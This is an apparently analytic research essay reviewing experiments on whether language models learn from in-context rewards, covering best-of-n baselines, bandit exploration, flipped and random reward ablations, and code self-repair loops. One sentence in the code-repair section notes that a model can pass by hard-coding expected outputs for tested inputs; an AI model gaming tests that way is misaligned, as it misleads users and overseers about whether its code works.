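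In the creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 had to write four paragraphs that ended with four given, unrelated sentences. It also graded each text's coherence from 1 to 10 against a fixed reference paragraph. A separate automatic judge, AlpacaEval, then compared the methods' texts in pairs, correcting for length. The loop won 93.8% of the comparisons, even though it entered its fiftieth text while best-of-n entered its highest-scoring text of fifty.

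Oddly, a single long answer did better against the loop than the best of fifty drafts did, so selecting drafts by coherence score seems to have helped very little. Perhaps many of the drafts tied on the ten-point scale, or the final judge used other criteria. The result is good evidence that the loop improved the writing, but it gives little indication of how best-of-n would do with a more discerning grader.

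ScienceWorld is a text-based simulation with 30 science tasks, such as changing the state of water. The agent moves between rooms, uses objects and earns points for completing parts of the task, up to a total of 100. Here the simulator provided the reward, and the model was the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. The loop reached an average best return of 88, compared with 75 for best-of-n, with standard errors of about one point.

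In this test, however, the history contained more than the number. It also included the simulator's reply to every action, such as that it did not recognise the command or that the sink was now running. A model can use these replies to avoid useless commands and go straight to the right room, even if it ignores the rewards. An independent draw has to discover all of this again. The 13-point gap therefore measures the value of remembering the environment as well as the value of the scores.

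### What fifty draws at 6% should have solved

With one short answer per problem, the model solved 6% of 100 Game of 24 problems. If every problem had a 6% chance of being solved on each draw, fifty draws would solve about 95% (1 − 0.94⁵⁰), more than the loop's 90%. Best-of-n actually solved 49%. The 6% figure is imprecise because the sample is small, but even a 2% chance on every problem would give 64% after fifty draws.

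The success rates must therefore differ greatly between problems. The simplest pattern that fits both figures has 51 problems that a fresh draw never solves and 49 that it solves 12% of the time. Similarly, if the rates follow a beta distribution, a standard smooth choice for probabilities that vary, the two figures imply that half of the problems have rates below about 1.2%. Reaching 90% coverage would then take tens of thousands of draws.

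How to interpret the loop's advantage depends on why these rates are so low. Half of the problems may be beyond GPT-4.1 when it starts from the puzzle alone. More independent samples would then barely help, and the loop's 90% would mean that earlier attempts and their scores led the model to solutions it almost never finds otherwise. This interpretation is the most favourable to the loop, and correcting for unequal compute would not change it.

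Alternatively, the draws may have lacked variety. If a wrong first step is slightly more probable than the alternatives, a model at a low temperature will choose it nearly every time. The model then has almost no chance of solving that problem, although it might solve it quickly at a higher temperature. (The temperature can't have been zero, since fifty identical draws would have solved only 6% of the problems.) If the draws did lack variety, the baseline was weak, and more varied sampling could close much of the gap without any feedback. Every second prompt in the loop included an instruction to give a different answer, which the prompts for independent draws lacked.

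Other results from the same experiments are mixed. One long answer solved 47% of the problems, almost as many as fifty short ones, so the model was capable of solving many of the hard problems. The standard task prompt prohibited trying again after a wrong answer, which rules out the search that a long answer contains. Fifty independent long answers would have been a much stronger baseline, and even two might have solved as many as 72%. However, an ablation that requested different answers without showing rewards did clearly worse than the full method, so variety alone does not explain the 90%. Counting the distinct answers among the fifty draws would help settle the question.

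### Attempts, tokens and dollars

The main comparisons give each method the same number of attempts. In the Game of 24, an attempt takes very roughly 100 tokens, and the task prompt, with its five worked examples, takes about 600. If reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one and there is no caching, fifty attempts in the loop cost as much as 160 independent draws, excluding GPT-4.1's grading. Under the beta distribution, 160 draws would solve about 61% of the problems, so unequal compute explains only a small part of the gap, unless the model of the success rates is badly wrong. In creative writing, the attempts are longer than the task prompt, so fifty attempts in the loop cost nearly as much as 295 independent draws, the figure for a prompt of negligible length.

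For ScienceWorld, Song and colleagues also plot returns against dollars spent. They report that the loop still outperforms independent sampling as the budget grows, despite its longer prompts. This is their best evidence on equal compute, although ScienceWorld is also the test in which the model saw more than scores. In a separate test on the abstracts of unseen papers, the loop did better with 200 attempts than best-of-n did with 1,024 draws.

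The mathematics results don't show how the loop compares with independent sampling, because the experiment had no best-of-n arm. On AIME problems, Qwen3-32B without its reasoning mode solved 22.5% in a single attempt, 43.3% with Self-Refine and 46.7% with the loop. The difference between the last two is one problem in 30. If all the problems were equally hard, three independent attempts with a perfect grader would solve 53%. The problems surely differ in difficulty, which would lower that figure, but the loop's prompt had room for at least 32 earlier attempts, and it is unknown how many problems 32 independent attempts would have solved.

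The advantage over verbal feedback also varies between models. Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode solved 80% of the AIME problems with the loop and 83.3% with Self-Refine. In creative writing with Microsoft's small model Phi-4, Self-Refine won 52% of its comparisons against the loop.

### Feedback that carries over to new inputs

In all of these tests, the model tries one problem many times, and any improvement applies only to that problem. In an earlier experiment, *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) instead gave a model thousands of different inputs and let it guess once at each. After each guess, the program reported only whether the guess was right.

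One of their tasks was Banking77, a collection of customers' questions to a bank, each of which belongs to one of 77 categories, such as a declined transfer. The prompt did not list the categories. It filled up with earlier questions, guesses and verdicts as the model worked through 10,000 questions. Every 500 questions, the researchers tested the model on 500 others that never appeared in the prompt's history. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on these test questions rose from 17.2% to 66.0%. With as many correctly labelled examples as its prompt could hold, the model reached 84.6%.

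The rise depended on how the program built the prompt. When it included every earlier guess, right or wrong, Llama's accuracy fell from 17.2% to 10.4%. The successful version discarded all wrong guesses and gave each correct one a 10% chance of appearing in each prompt. The random selection made the prompts, and therefore the guesses, more varied. A simpler version kept all the correct guesses and raised the temperature to 2. It did almost as well on Banking77, at 64.8%, but its accuracy was less stable.

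So the reward mainly filtered out wrong guesses, and the model then did ordinary in-context learning from the correct ones. Part of the gain did not need this filtering. Llama reached 30.8% with a random tenth of all its guesses in the prompt and no verdicts, presumably because the old questions and guesses gave it some idea of the categories. But it could also learn categories without meaningful names. When Monea and colleagues replaced the names with numbered labels, accuracy rose from 1.8% to 35.0%, or to 45.4% with the simpler version.

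This differs in kind from best-of-n sampling, which needs a grader for every question. With one, a sampler could try all 77 categories and never fail, but a bank that could grade new questions would already have the answers and would not need the model. Without a grader, a fresh draw on a new question is right 17.2% of the time, however many earlier questions someone has graded. The loop's history raises that to 66.0%, and once collected, it can be reused for any number of later questions.

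That doesn't quite show that the examples had to be collected in a loop. The model could instead guess once at each of the 10,000 questions independently, and the correct guesses could then be put in the prompt. At 17.2% accuracy, this would yield about 1,700 examples, roughly as many as fit into Llama's prompt. They would probably be concentrated in the categories the model already guesses well, while the loop collected about 5,400 correct guesses and could build on each new category it found. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how much of the 66.0% depends on the model seeing its earlier successes while it was still guessing.

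Including the history also required a lot of computation. Because every prompt contained a new random selection, the program could reuse almost no cached text, and a full Banking77 run processed about 102 million tokens, or 10,000 per question. Monea and colleagues reduced the total to about 540,000 by keeping eight histories and adding new examples to each at random, so that most of every prompt could come from the cache. With Llama, accuracy was nearly as good. With the smaller Phi-3.5-mini, accuracy collapsed because one history became biased toward a single category and the bias spread to the others.

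### Exploration in bandit tasks

Monea and colleagues had to add randomness because the model did not explore enough. Other researchers have studied this weakness with bandit problems, in which a player has to try each option often enough to find the best one without spending too many turns on the others. In a loop, the model faces a similar choice at every attempt between refining its best answer so far and trying something else. Independent draws can't get stuck on an early answer, because the model never sees it.

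In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a choice of five buttons. One button paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. In more than 60% of the 500-round runs with a basic prompt, GPT-4 soon stopped choosing the best button and never returned to it. Some other combinations of model and prompt failed in the opposite way and kept choosing all the buttons about equally often.

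The only combination of model and prompt that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a request to reason step by step, and a table showing how often each button had been pressed and its average reward. GPT-4 failed when the same prompt contained the raw history instead of the table. A table like this is easy to make for five buttons, but not for essays or programs, where almost every attempt is new.

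Studies from 2025 found that reasoning helped to some extent. Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, tested models on Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. Most models did worse than humans, with the exception of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) found that reasoning raised models to human levels of directed exploration (deliberately trying the options they knew least about) when the rewards were stable, but not when they changed over time. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found that models often failed to act on what they knew, and that further training with reinforcement learning increased their exploration.

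By 2026, some models could match UCB1, a classical algorithm that adds a bonus to the average reward of options it has rarely tried, on a simple bandit. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested models on three options with fixed rewards of 75, 50 and 25 points. Regret ran from 0, for always choosing the best option, to 1, for always choosing the worst. When the options had meaningless names, Qwen3-32B scored 0.15 to 0.16, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and UCB1 both scored 0.15. OLMo-3.1-32B did worse, at 0.29 to 0.47. The prompts again contained the average reward of each option, so these results aren't evidence that the models can keep track of a long raw history.

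The options' names had a large effect on regret. When the worst option was labelled "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the story around the task, and OLMo's reached 1.00 in one story. These labels affected Gemini much less, but its regret rose to 0.56 in a clothing-recommendation task when general knowledge favoured the wrong item. Each condition had only ten runs, though the largest effects are too big to be noise. In a loop where a model proposes answers and sees their scores, the answers always have meaning, so the model may keep returning to one that looks right even after it has scored badly.

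Austin and colleagues also found that models explored much more after negative rewards than after positive ones. Subtracting 100 from every reward doesn't affect the choices of a bandit algorithm like UCB1, but it might change how soon a language model abandons an early answer, so the scoring scale is part of the method. The scores in Song and colleagues' tests were never below zero, which on this evidence would encourage a model to keep its current answer.

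Even a strong model can settle on an option too early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 assign arithmetic questions to one of two helpers, which were right 60% and 50% of the time. In most of the 30 runs, GPT-5 settled on one helper, sometimes the worse one, within the first few of the 50 rounds and stayed with it. This mistake is less serious than it sounds, because someone who tested each helper 25 times would still rank them wrongly about a quarter of the time, and always using the worse one loses only five of an expected 30 correct answers. But GPT-5 made its choice after far fewer tests than that and did not revise it.

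Choosing what to try and learning from the result are separate skills, and reasoning has helped models more with the learning. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) uses a game with four buttons, where three show red half the time and one shows red 90% of the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the odd one. Because the presses earn nothing, the researchers could calculate how much of a player's shortfall came from poor choices of button and how much from poor use of the evidence. In eight models, extended reasoning reduced the loss from poor use of evidence by 10.9 percentage points and the loss from poor choices by only 3.0. With extended reasoning, several models used the evidence at least as well as humans, but every model still chose buttons less well than humans did.

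A model in a loop has to invent its own options, unlike in a bandit problem, where they are known in advance. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) comes closer to that situation with a simulated laboratory. There are 160,000 possible proteins, each written as four letters, and most do not work. The model can make 60 noisy measurements, of new or already tested proteins, and must then name the best protein it can. The models had no tools, and no memory beyond the record of past measurements in each prompt. On an artificial landscape, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 spent 75% to 94% of their measurements on re-tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro spent 14% and often chose its final protein because of a single lucky reading.

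All five models in the study, including GPT-6.1 Sol, ended with a worse protein than a simple script that kept changing one letter of its best candidate. The script used the same kind of local search that solved the ten-bit puzzle. But on data from two real proteins, GPT-6.1 Sol's final choices scored slightly above the script's, though the lead on one of them may be due to chance.

Caution about noise does not fully explain the re-testing. When Karim and Keon made every reading exact, the three models that re-tested most still used half to nearly all of their measurements on candidates they had already tested, which could give no new information. The models had difficulty generating new candidates. In the data for one real protein, DeepSeek tested an average of only 2.4 different candidates per run. A summary of past readings barely changed the models' behaviour, but a list of untried candidates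 reduced re-testing in all three, and two of them then made much better final choices on that protein. When a loop stalls this way, a few fresh draws from the original task prompt could also supply new candidates.

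## Experiments that falsify or remove the reward

The loop beats best-of-n sampling in the Game of 24, but the scores may not be the reason, since unscored attempts might have helped as much. The direct test is to falsify or remove the scores and see whether the improvement remains.

If three attempts scored 3, 0 and 6, an experimenter can delete the scores, replace them with random ones, or flip them to 3, 6 and 0 so that the worst attempt appears to be the best. A model that learns from the scores should improve less when they are missing or random. Flipped scores should push it towards the worst attempt and make its answers worse over time. If the model improves equally in every condition, the improvement must come from something else in the prompt.

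An unchanged curve can also mean that the scores were redundant. If the target is 24, a model can detect without a score that an answer of 36 is wrong, and it may ignore a score that contradicts its own evaluation. The result then wouldn't carry over to tasks where the model can't evaluate its own answers.

### Zeroed and missing scores

Song and colleagues ran several altered versions of their loop on the Game of 24, creative writing and ScienceWorld. One version kept the true rewards but always gave the exploitation instruction. It did about as well as the full method, so the loop's advantage did not depend on repeated requests for a different answer.

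Three other changes lowered the running best: limiting the prompt to the last three attempts, setting every reward in the prompt to zero, and leaving the rewards out while always asking for a different answer. Song and colleagues conclude that the loop does more than produce varied answers and keep the best.

These ablations are weaker evidence than they look. The version without rewards also removed the exploitation instruction, so its result can't be attributed to the rewards alone. Replacing rewards with zeros also gives the model false information, and in the Game of 24 a model that relied on them would abandon a good first step. The short-history version shows that keeping more attempts in context helps, but it would also help a model that used them only to avoid repeating itself. Song and colleagues did not try random or flipped scores.

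### Attention to the reward label

Song and colleagues also looked inside the model Qwen3-32B for a response to the reward. An attention head is a part of a transformer that controls how much each earlier token contributes to processing the current one. For each of 100 creative-writing problems, they put five attempts in the prompt and gave each a reward of 1 or 10 at random. They measured each head's attention to each attempt and subtracted its attention to the same attempt when all five rewards were 1. Because the rewards were random, the quality of the text can't explain a consistent difference.

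Of the 2,048 heads in the last 32 layers, 597 responded to the label at the 5% significance level, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Among the 597 heads, 249 attended more to high-reward attempts and 348 attended more to low-reward attempts. The responses may be weak, because with 500 observations per head, a correlation of about 0.09 is significant even though it accounts for less than 1% of the variation in attention.

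A model can attend to a reward without learning from it. Some heads may respond to "1" and "10" as different pieces of text, whatever the numbers stand for. Presenting the same numbers as something else, such as page numbers, would test this. Even a head that tracks reward may have no effect on what the model writes next. Song and colleagues did not disable any heads. The evidence would be much stronger if disabling the 597 heads stopped the loop's scores from rising, while disabling 597 others did not.

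### True, flipped, random and absent rewards

Kwon, Koh and colleagues published the missing experiments in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (October 2026). They ran the small model Qwen-3.5-9B on 40 tasks each from ScienceWorld, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The last two are sets of short Python exercises. The reward for a program was the share of tests it passed. The loop made 50 attempts at each exercise, with up to ten randomly chosen earlier attempts in the prompt. On ScienceWorld it made ten attempts and kept them all in the prompt.

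The model's attempts scored well above the average attempt made without any context, whether the rewards were true, flipped, random or absent. Flipped rewards led to slightly lower scores than true ones on the programming tasks. Scores with random rewards or no rewards were about the same as with true ones on every task. Llama-3.1-8B behaved similarly on ScienceWorld.

| Advantage of true rewards at the last attempt (95% interval) | Over random rewards | Over no rewards |
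|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, percentage points | +0.5 (−6.4 to 7.5) | +3.7 (−5.6 to 13.0) |
| MBPP+, percentage points | +2.8 (−4.2 to 9.8) | +1.4 (−6.4 to 9.1) |
| ScienceWorld, points | −0.8 (−9.4 to 7.9) | +2.0 (−6.7 to 10.6) |

With only 40 tasks per benchmark, these intervals are wide enough to include effects that would matter in practice. In a companion test on MBPP, the model's programs passed about 25% of the tests on average, so an extra nine or ten points would be a large improvement. Kwon and colleagues did not report the same statistical test for flipped rewards, although the curves for the programming tasks differed most in that condition.

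The baseline is the mean score of fresh attempts, which is much lower than the best score among n attempts. All four versions of the loop could therefore score above the baseline and still score below best-of-n sampling.

### How many tasks depended on the reward

In a running loop, false rewards also change the model's later attempts, so the prompts soon differ in more than their rewards. Kwon and colleagues therefore ran a second test with fixed prompts. They drew five independent attempts at each exercise, put them in the prompt with true, random or flipped rewards, and had the model try again. They tested six models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on 30 exercises from each of the two programming sets, for a total of 360 model-exercise pairs.

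In 213 pairs, true rewards did not improve on sampling without context. In another 133, they did, but random or flipped rewards did at least as well. True rewards beat all three alternatives (sampling without context, random rewards and flipped rewards) in only 14 pairs, or 3.9%.

The figure of 14 is too low even for a reward that has no effect, so it may not be the strong evidence against learning from reward that it appears to be. If the rewards made no difference and ties were rare, true rewards would score highest by luck in at least a third of the 147 improving pairs, or 49, and 14 is too far below that to plausibly be due to chance. The expected share is somewhat more than a third because these are the pairs in which the score with true rewards happened to be high.

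Ties probably explain this, because Kwon and colleagues count them as evidence that the reward didn't matter. Each score is an average over 15 answers to a short exercise, so two conditions will often tie, especially when both reach 100%. Consistent with this, GPT-5-mini improved on 23 of the 30 HumanEval+ exercises, but true rewards beat both kinds of false reward on only one.

The 14 pairs are hard to interpret without the number of ties. If 105 of the 147 improving pairs were ties, true rewards won a third of the other 42, as they would by chance. If 126 were ties, true rewards won two thirds of the other 21, which would suggest a real effect. The mean difference between true and false rewards on only the tasks that left room for improvement would be more informative.

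The test has two other weaknesses. First, when all five attempts have the same score, the model can't use the scores to tell which is better, so even a perfect learner could gain little from them. Second, the context may not have helped. Scores exceeded the baseline in 41% of pairs, but luck alone would produce about 50% if the context had no effect and there were no ties. Kwon and colleagues also classified the tasks from the running loop in this way. On MBPP+, true rewards beat both kinds of false reward in half of the improving tasks. Kwon and colleagues see this as a limit on the reward's role, but luck alone would produce this result in between a third and a half of those tasks.

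### Repetition of earlier attempts

A more sensitive test is to check whether the model repeats good attempts from its prompt more often and bad ones less often, as it should if it is learning from reward. Kwon and colleagues put ten attempts at a programming task in the prompt of Qwen-3.5-9B. They drew 500 new programs in each condition and counted exact repeats of the best and worst attempts, treating two programs as the same if they had the same structure after parsing.

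They also calculated how much including an attempt in the prompt raised the attempt's average log-probability per token. A rise of 0.416, for example, multiplies the probability of a typical token by e^0.416, or about 1.5.

| Prompt | Rise in log-probability, worst attempt | Rise, best attempt | Repeats of the worst | Repeats of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | – | – | 0.7% | 1.1% |
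| Ten attempts, no rewards | 0.416 | 0.162 | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Ten attempts, true rewards | 0.360 | 0.173 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, with the tracked attempt's reward flipped | 0.474 | 0.145 | 3.0% | 1.6% |

Every change is in the direction that learning from reward predicts. Kwon and colleagues nevertheless call the reward's effect small, because the largest change in log-probability from adding a reward is 0.058, about 14% of the 0.416 change from showing the attempt. But the 0.058 is the difference between a false reward and no reward. The difference between the false reward and the true one is 0.114, or 27% of the effect of showing the attempt.

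The estimate also depends on which attempt is measured. Showing the best attempt without a reward raised its repeat rate by 0.7 percentage points, and adding the true rewards raised it by another 1.2, so by this measure the reward mattered more than seeing the attempt. These small differences are uncertain because the paper's appendix gives repeat rates of 3.6% and 2.4% for the flipped condition, while the main text gives 3.0% and 1.6%.

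Moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt had a larger effect, raising its repeat rate from 3.0% to 13.2%. Moving the worst attempt there raised its repeat rate only from 2.5% to 3.2%, so the model was not just copying whatever came last. It may have followed the reward or recognised better code. Flipping the rewards while keeping the attempts in these positions would show which explanation is right.

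When the model wrote a short thought before answering, it repeated the best attempt in 5.7% of cases and the worst in 1.3%. The ratio between the two rose from 1.2 to more than 4, which suggests that a model makes better use of its earlier attempts if it reasons about them first. This test also did not include a version with false rewards.

Repeating an earlier program wastes an attempt if only the best result so far counts. When the prompt contained only the task, 16.3% of the new programs matched one of ten earlier attempts. Adding those attempts and their true rewards to the prompt raised this to 30.5%. Labelling all ten as complete failures lowered the figure only to about 27%, and an instruction to try something different left it at about 30%. If the same rates held throughout a run, about 35 of 50 attempts in a loop would be new, compared with 42 of 50 independent draws. When Kwon and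 colleagues replaced the attempts with a written summary of what had gone wrong, repetition fell to about 12%.

### Shuffled and broken attempts

If the scores contribute little, most of the benefit must come from the attempts themselves. To find out what makes the attempts useful, Kwon and colleagues gave Qwen-3.5-9B ten damaged attempts from an earlier run of the loop. They had reordered the middle lines or actions, spliced pieces of different attempts together, or inserted a random token that caused a syntax error.

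| Attempts in the prompt | MBPP, mean share of tests passed | ScienceWorld, mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts at the task | 0.250 | −32.5 |
| Attempts from a run of the loop | 0.245 | −42.2 |
| The same, middle part shuffled | 0.243 | −38.6 |
| The same, spliced together | 0.251 | −39.7 |
| The same, with a syntax error | 0.242 | – |
| Attempts at another task | 0.122 | −43.0 |
| Random tokens or random valid actions | 0.102 | −68.2 |

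The damage made no measurable difference. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the model relies on the surface form of the attempts rather than their meaning, as long as they are real attempts at the same task. They compare this with earlier findings that random labels do little harm to ordinary in-context learning.

But a program with its lines out of order or a stray token in the middle still contains the right functions and most of the method, and a model that can write Python can probably work out what the program was meant to do. The experiment therefore shows only that the attempts need not run or be in order. The ScienceWorld scores also don't support the claim that the attempts must come from the same task, because attempts at another task did about as well there as the loop's own history (−43.0 and −42.2, with standard deviations of 3 to 4).

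The comparison in the first two rows is stronger evidence against using a loop. On MBPP, ten attempts from the loop were no more useful as context than ten independent ones, and on ScienceWorld they were less useful, so drawing the ten in parallel would have worked at least as well.

### Where false scores do harm

On ScienceWorld, Kwon and colleagues replaced the numerical rewards with four labels ranging from "failure" to "success". The model did about as well with true labels as with true numbers, but clearly worse with flipped labels than with true ones. With numbers, its results for flipped and true rewards had been indistinguishable. The model could evidently use a reward, but it had trouble interpreting a cumulative score that could fall as low as −100.

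Monea and colleagues also gave their rewards in words, but their results suggest the opposite of Kwon's. When they removed or inverted the verdicts on the model's guesses in tasks such as Banking77, most of the improvement disappeared, and they call the remainder negligible. The model still performed well when they inverted only 10% of the verdicts. In Banking77, a verdict gives the model information it lacks, because a customer's question doesn't reveal the bank's name for its category. A short program, by contrast, contains most of the evidence about whether it is correct.

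A program around the model can also use the reward to select which attempts the model sees. Monea and colleagues, for example, discarded wrong guesses, and Kwon and colleagues found that prompts with the highest-scoring attempts worked better than prompts with the lowest-scoring ones. The reward can thus have a larger effect through this selection than as text in the prompt.

A model may fail to use feedback even when it lacks the relevant knowledge. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, had models search for genes that strongly affect some property of a cell when switched off. The models chose 128 genes in each of five rounds. The researchers then shuffled the results, so that each gene appeared with another gene's outcome. Averaged over five datasets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 53 of these genes with true results and 54 with shuffled ones.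 The feedback contained usable information, since at least one of two standard statistical methods found more genes than the smaller language models on nearly every dataset. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) describes a system for the same kind of search that uses a language model for only the first three of ten rounds. A small network trained to adapt to the results chooses the genes in the remaining rounds.

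Strong recent models follow scores closely when they only have to choose from a list. *ReplayLens* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed GPT-6 Astra 24 past results for four ways of collecting data and had it pick one of the four for the next task. Reassigning the scores changed about 81% of its choices, while moving each option together with its score changed none. It always chose the option with the highest average score.

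Xu and colleagues also let Astra run experiments. It started with eight results for machine-learning configurations, tested three more and submitted one. Shuffling the eight scores lowered its final result from 0.618 to 0.359, even though the three new measurements were accurate. Astra's reliance on the scores therefore made it vulnerable to false ones. With the true scores, it did hardly better than random search, which reached 0.610 by testing three configurations at random and using the scores only to choose the best one on record to submit.

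False verdicts can also stop a model from correcting itself. In *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*, Tu, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models the same verdict after every attempt, either always "correct" or always "incorrect". On the AIME 2025 problems, o4-mini reached 91.1% with its own criticism as feedback, 83.3% when every verdict was "incorrect" and 73.3% when every verdict was "correct". GPT-5 mini's scores varied much less, at 93.3%, 91.7% and 90.0% in the same three conditions.

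In the same study, true verdicts raised accuracy on these problems to 84.6%, from 74.1% when the model saw its earlier attempts without feedback, for almost the same number of tokens. But the model can also use a true verdict to decide when to keep its answer. Best-of-n sampling with the same grader has that advantage too, so the ten-point difference isn't all due to learning.

### What could explain the conflict

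| | Song and colleagues' ablations | Kwon and colleagues' running loop |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4.1; GPT-4.1 mini on ScienceWorld | Qwen-3.5-9B |
| Tasks | Game of 24, creative writing, ScienceWorld | HumanEval+, MBPP+, ScienceWorld |
| Reward | Per step, except in creative writing | One final number |
| Attempts in the prompt | As many as fit | At most ten |
| Altered rewards | All zero, or absent with a new instruction | Flipped, random or absent |
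| Main measure | Running best | Mean score of the latest attempt |

Both studies use ScienceWorld, so it is the best place to look for the cause of their disagreement. Song and colleagues put the reward next to each action, so GPT-4.1 mini's context showed that focusing on the water had earned 66 points and that the next five actions had earned nothing. Kwon and colleagues showed the total for the whole episode. Removing a total loses much less information than removing a score for every step. In the Game of 24, where step scores can shrink the search from thousands of sequences to dozens, this difference could account for most of the disagreement.

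The models' abilities probably matter too. Qwen-3.5-9B scored below zero on average in the ScienceWorld test with damaged attempts, and it had to name each action in at most 32 tokens without explanation. The difference in measures could also hide an effect. If rewards made some attempts much better and others worse, the running best would rise while the mean stayed the same.

Creative writing is harder to explain this way, because the model saw only one score per text. The main remaining differences in that task are the number of attempts in the prompt and the kind of false reward. A score of zero is odd on a scale from 1 to 10, and random scores might have done less harm.

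To settle the matter, an experimenter could run the loop with true rewards and stop it at several points. At each point, the experimenter would make four copies of the prompt, with the rewards left true, shuffled among the attempts, flipped or removed. The model would make its next attempts from each copy, with the same instruction. Shuffling is better than zeroing because it keeps the same numbers and breaks only their link to the attempts. The experimenter would repeat this with step scores and with totals, in a small model and a strong one, and record the mean, the best of several attempts and the number of ties.

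The tasks should include some where a model can't easily judge its own answers, such as Song and colleagues' test on the abstracts of unseen papers. The reward was the share of the real abstract that the model's version recovered, and it reached 0.59 in the loop, compared with 0.44 for the best of 1,024 draws. Longer texts recover more by this measure, so the loop might have gained partly by writing more. Shuffling the scores would remove any gain from the reward but leave any gain from length alone.

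Such an experiment would also need many more tasks. On HumanEval+, 40 tasks gave a margin of error of about seven percentage points for the difference between true and random rewards. Reducing that margin to two points would take about 480 tasks, nearly three times as many as HumanEval contains.

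## Code repair compared with fresh samples

In Kwon and colleagues' programming experiments, the model saw only the share of tests that each earlier program had passed. The output of a failed test can be much more informative. Suppose a model writes a median function that works on lists of odd length but returns 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4]. A score of two tests out of three doesn't show what is wrong. The test output gives the input, the expected answer of 2.5 and the actual answer of 3, which suggests that the function mishandles lists of even length.

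A repair loop uses this execution feedback. The model writes a program and a test suite runs it. If a test fails, the model gets the task again with its failed program and the test output, and writes a new version. The loop ends when every test passes or the budget runs out. In most of the experiments on this method, usually called self-repair, the prompt contains only one failed program at a time, so it doesn't keep growing as a full history would. (Program-search systems also edit the best program so far, but they aim for a higher score instead of a pass.)

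Code allows the cleanest comparison of repair with fresh samples because both methods can use the same automatic grader, which takes little compute. Neither needs a model to choose the final answer, since the user can take the first program that passes. Experimenters can also remove the failed program, the notice of failure or the test output from the prompt to find out which part matters. The main weakness is that tests miss some faults. If the same tests supply the feedback and decide the score, a model can even pass by hard-coding the expected outputs for the tested inputs.

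Some faults are much easier to repair than others. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) gave seven models up to four repair attempts per exercise. On HumanEval, they fixed about 77% of the programs that had used an undefined name and 66% of those with a syntax error, but only 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong answer. The error message for an undefined name identifies it, but the model has to find the cause of a wrong answer itself. However, an undefined name is often a slip that a fresh sample would also avoid, so these rates don't measure how much the feedback helped.

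### Early results at equal budgets

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, June 2023) made the first careful comparison. It tested Code Llama 13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HumanEval and on 300 problems from APPS, a collection of competition and interview problems. Each model first wrote several independent drafts. When a draft failed, the model saw the error message, explained the fault and wrote a repair. Each draft and repair counted as one sample, and the baseline was the same number of independent samples.

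The result depended on how the budget was divided between drafts and repairs. With GPT-4 on APPS, ten drafts with one repair each had a pass rate 1.05 times that of 20 fresh samples, while two drafts with ten repairs each had 0.97 times that of 22 fresh samples. A larger set of drafts is more likely to include one that is nearly right, and repeated repairs of a hopeless draft are mostly wasted. Repair gained little or nothing at small budgets and somewhat more at large ones. GPT-4's best setting had a pass rate 8% above that of fresh samples. Measuring the budget in tokens written, including the explanations, did not change the overall pattern.

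Stronger models did not always gain more from repair. On APPS, GPT-4 benefited clearly and GPT-3.5 hardly at all, but on HumanEval the much weaker Code Llama gained up to 10%. Olausson and colleagues point out that repairs and fresh samples both succeed more often on easier problems, which makes it hard to predict which approach will do better.

The quality of the explanation made a larger difference. When GPT-4 explained GPT-3.5's mistakes, GPT-3.5's repairs beat its fresh samples at every budget. In another test, 16 programmers explained the faults in 40 failed GPT-4 programs. GPT-4's repairs passed 33.3% of the time with its own explanations and 52.6% with the programmers'. Of 80 explanations from each source, 32 of GPT-4's and 7 of the programmers' were clearly inaccurate. The tests had exposed the same failures in both cases, so GPT-4's main limitation was working out their causes.

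In October 2024, Zheng, Decugis and colleagues found in *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* that a repair loop could do worse than fresh samples. They used CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems with a few public tests each. These tests supplied the feedback and helped to choose which program to submit, and further tests decided whether it was correct. With three programs and one submission per problem, GPT-4o solved 27.6% of problems with independent samples and 23.1% with the loop. Llama 3.1 405B did better with the loop, solving 35.4% compared with 32.9%. The benchmark has 165 problems, so the differences are about seven problems for GPT-4o and four for Llama.

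Asking the models to reason, both in the loop and in independent samples, changed the comparison. The loop then solved 31.5% with GPT-4o, compared with 29.0% for independent samples, and 40.1% with Llama 405B, compared with 31.8%. However, the temperature was only 0.2, which puts independent samples at a disadvantage.

Zheng and colleagues also varied the number of attempts in each chain and the detail of the feedback. When Llama 3.1 70B could write 100 programs and submit ten, chains of at most three attempts gave the best results. More detailed feedback made successive programs more alike, and most models did best when the feedback only listed the failed tests or reported a failure. Detailed feedback can therefore help a model fix a small bug, but it can also keep the model working on a bad approach.

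### Five attempts with newer models

By April 2026, the results looked better for repair. All seven models Arimbur tested solved more problems when they could repair their programs, but extra independent samples would also have helped. Arimbur therefore took four of the models and compared up to five attempts in a repair loop with five independent samples on HumanEval.

| Model | Solved with repair | Tokens | Solved with fresh samples | Tokens | Fresh tokens with early stopping (estimate) |
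|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 195,000 | 79.9% | 219,000 | 101,000 |
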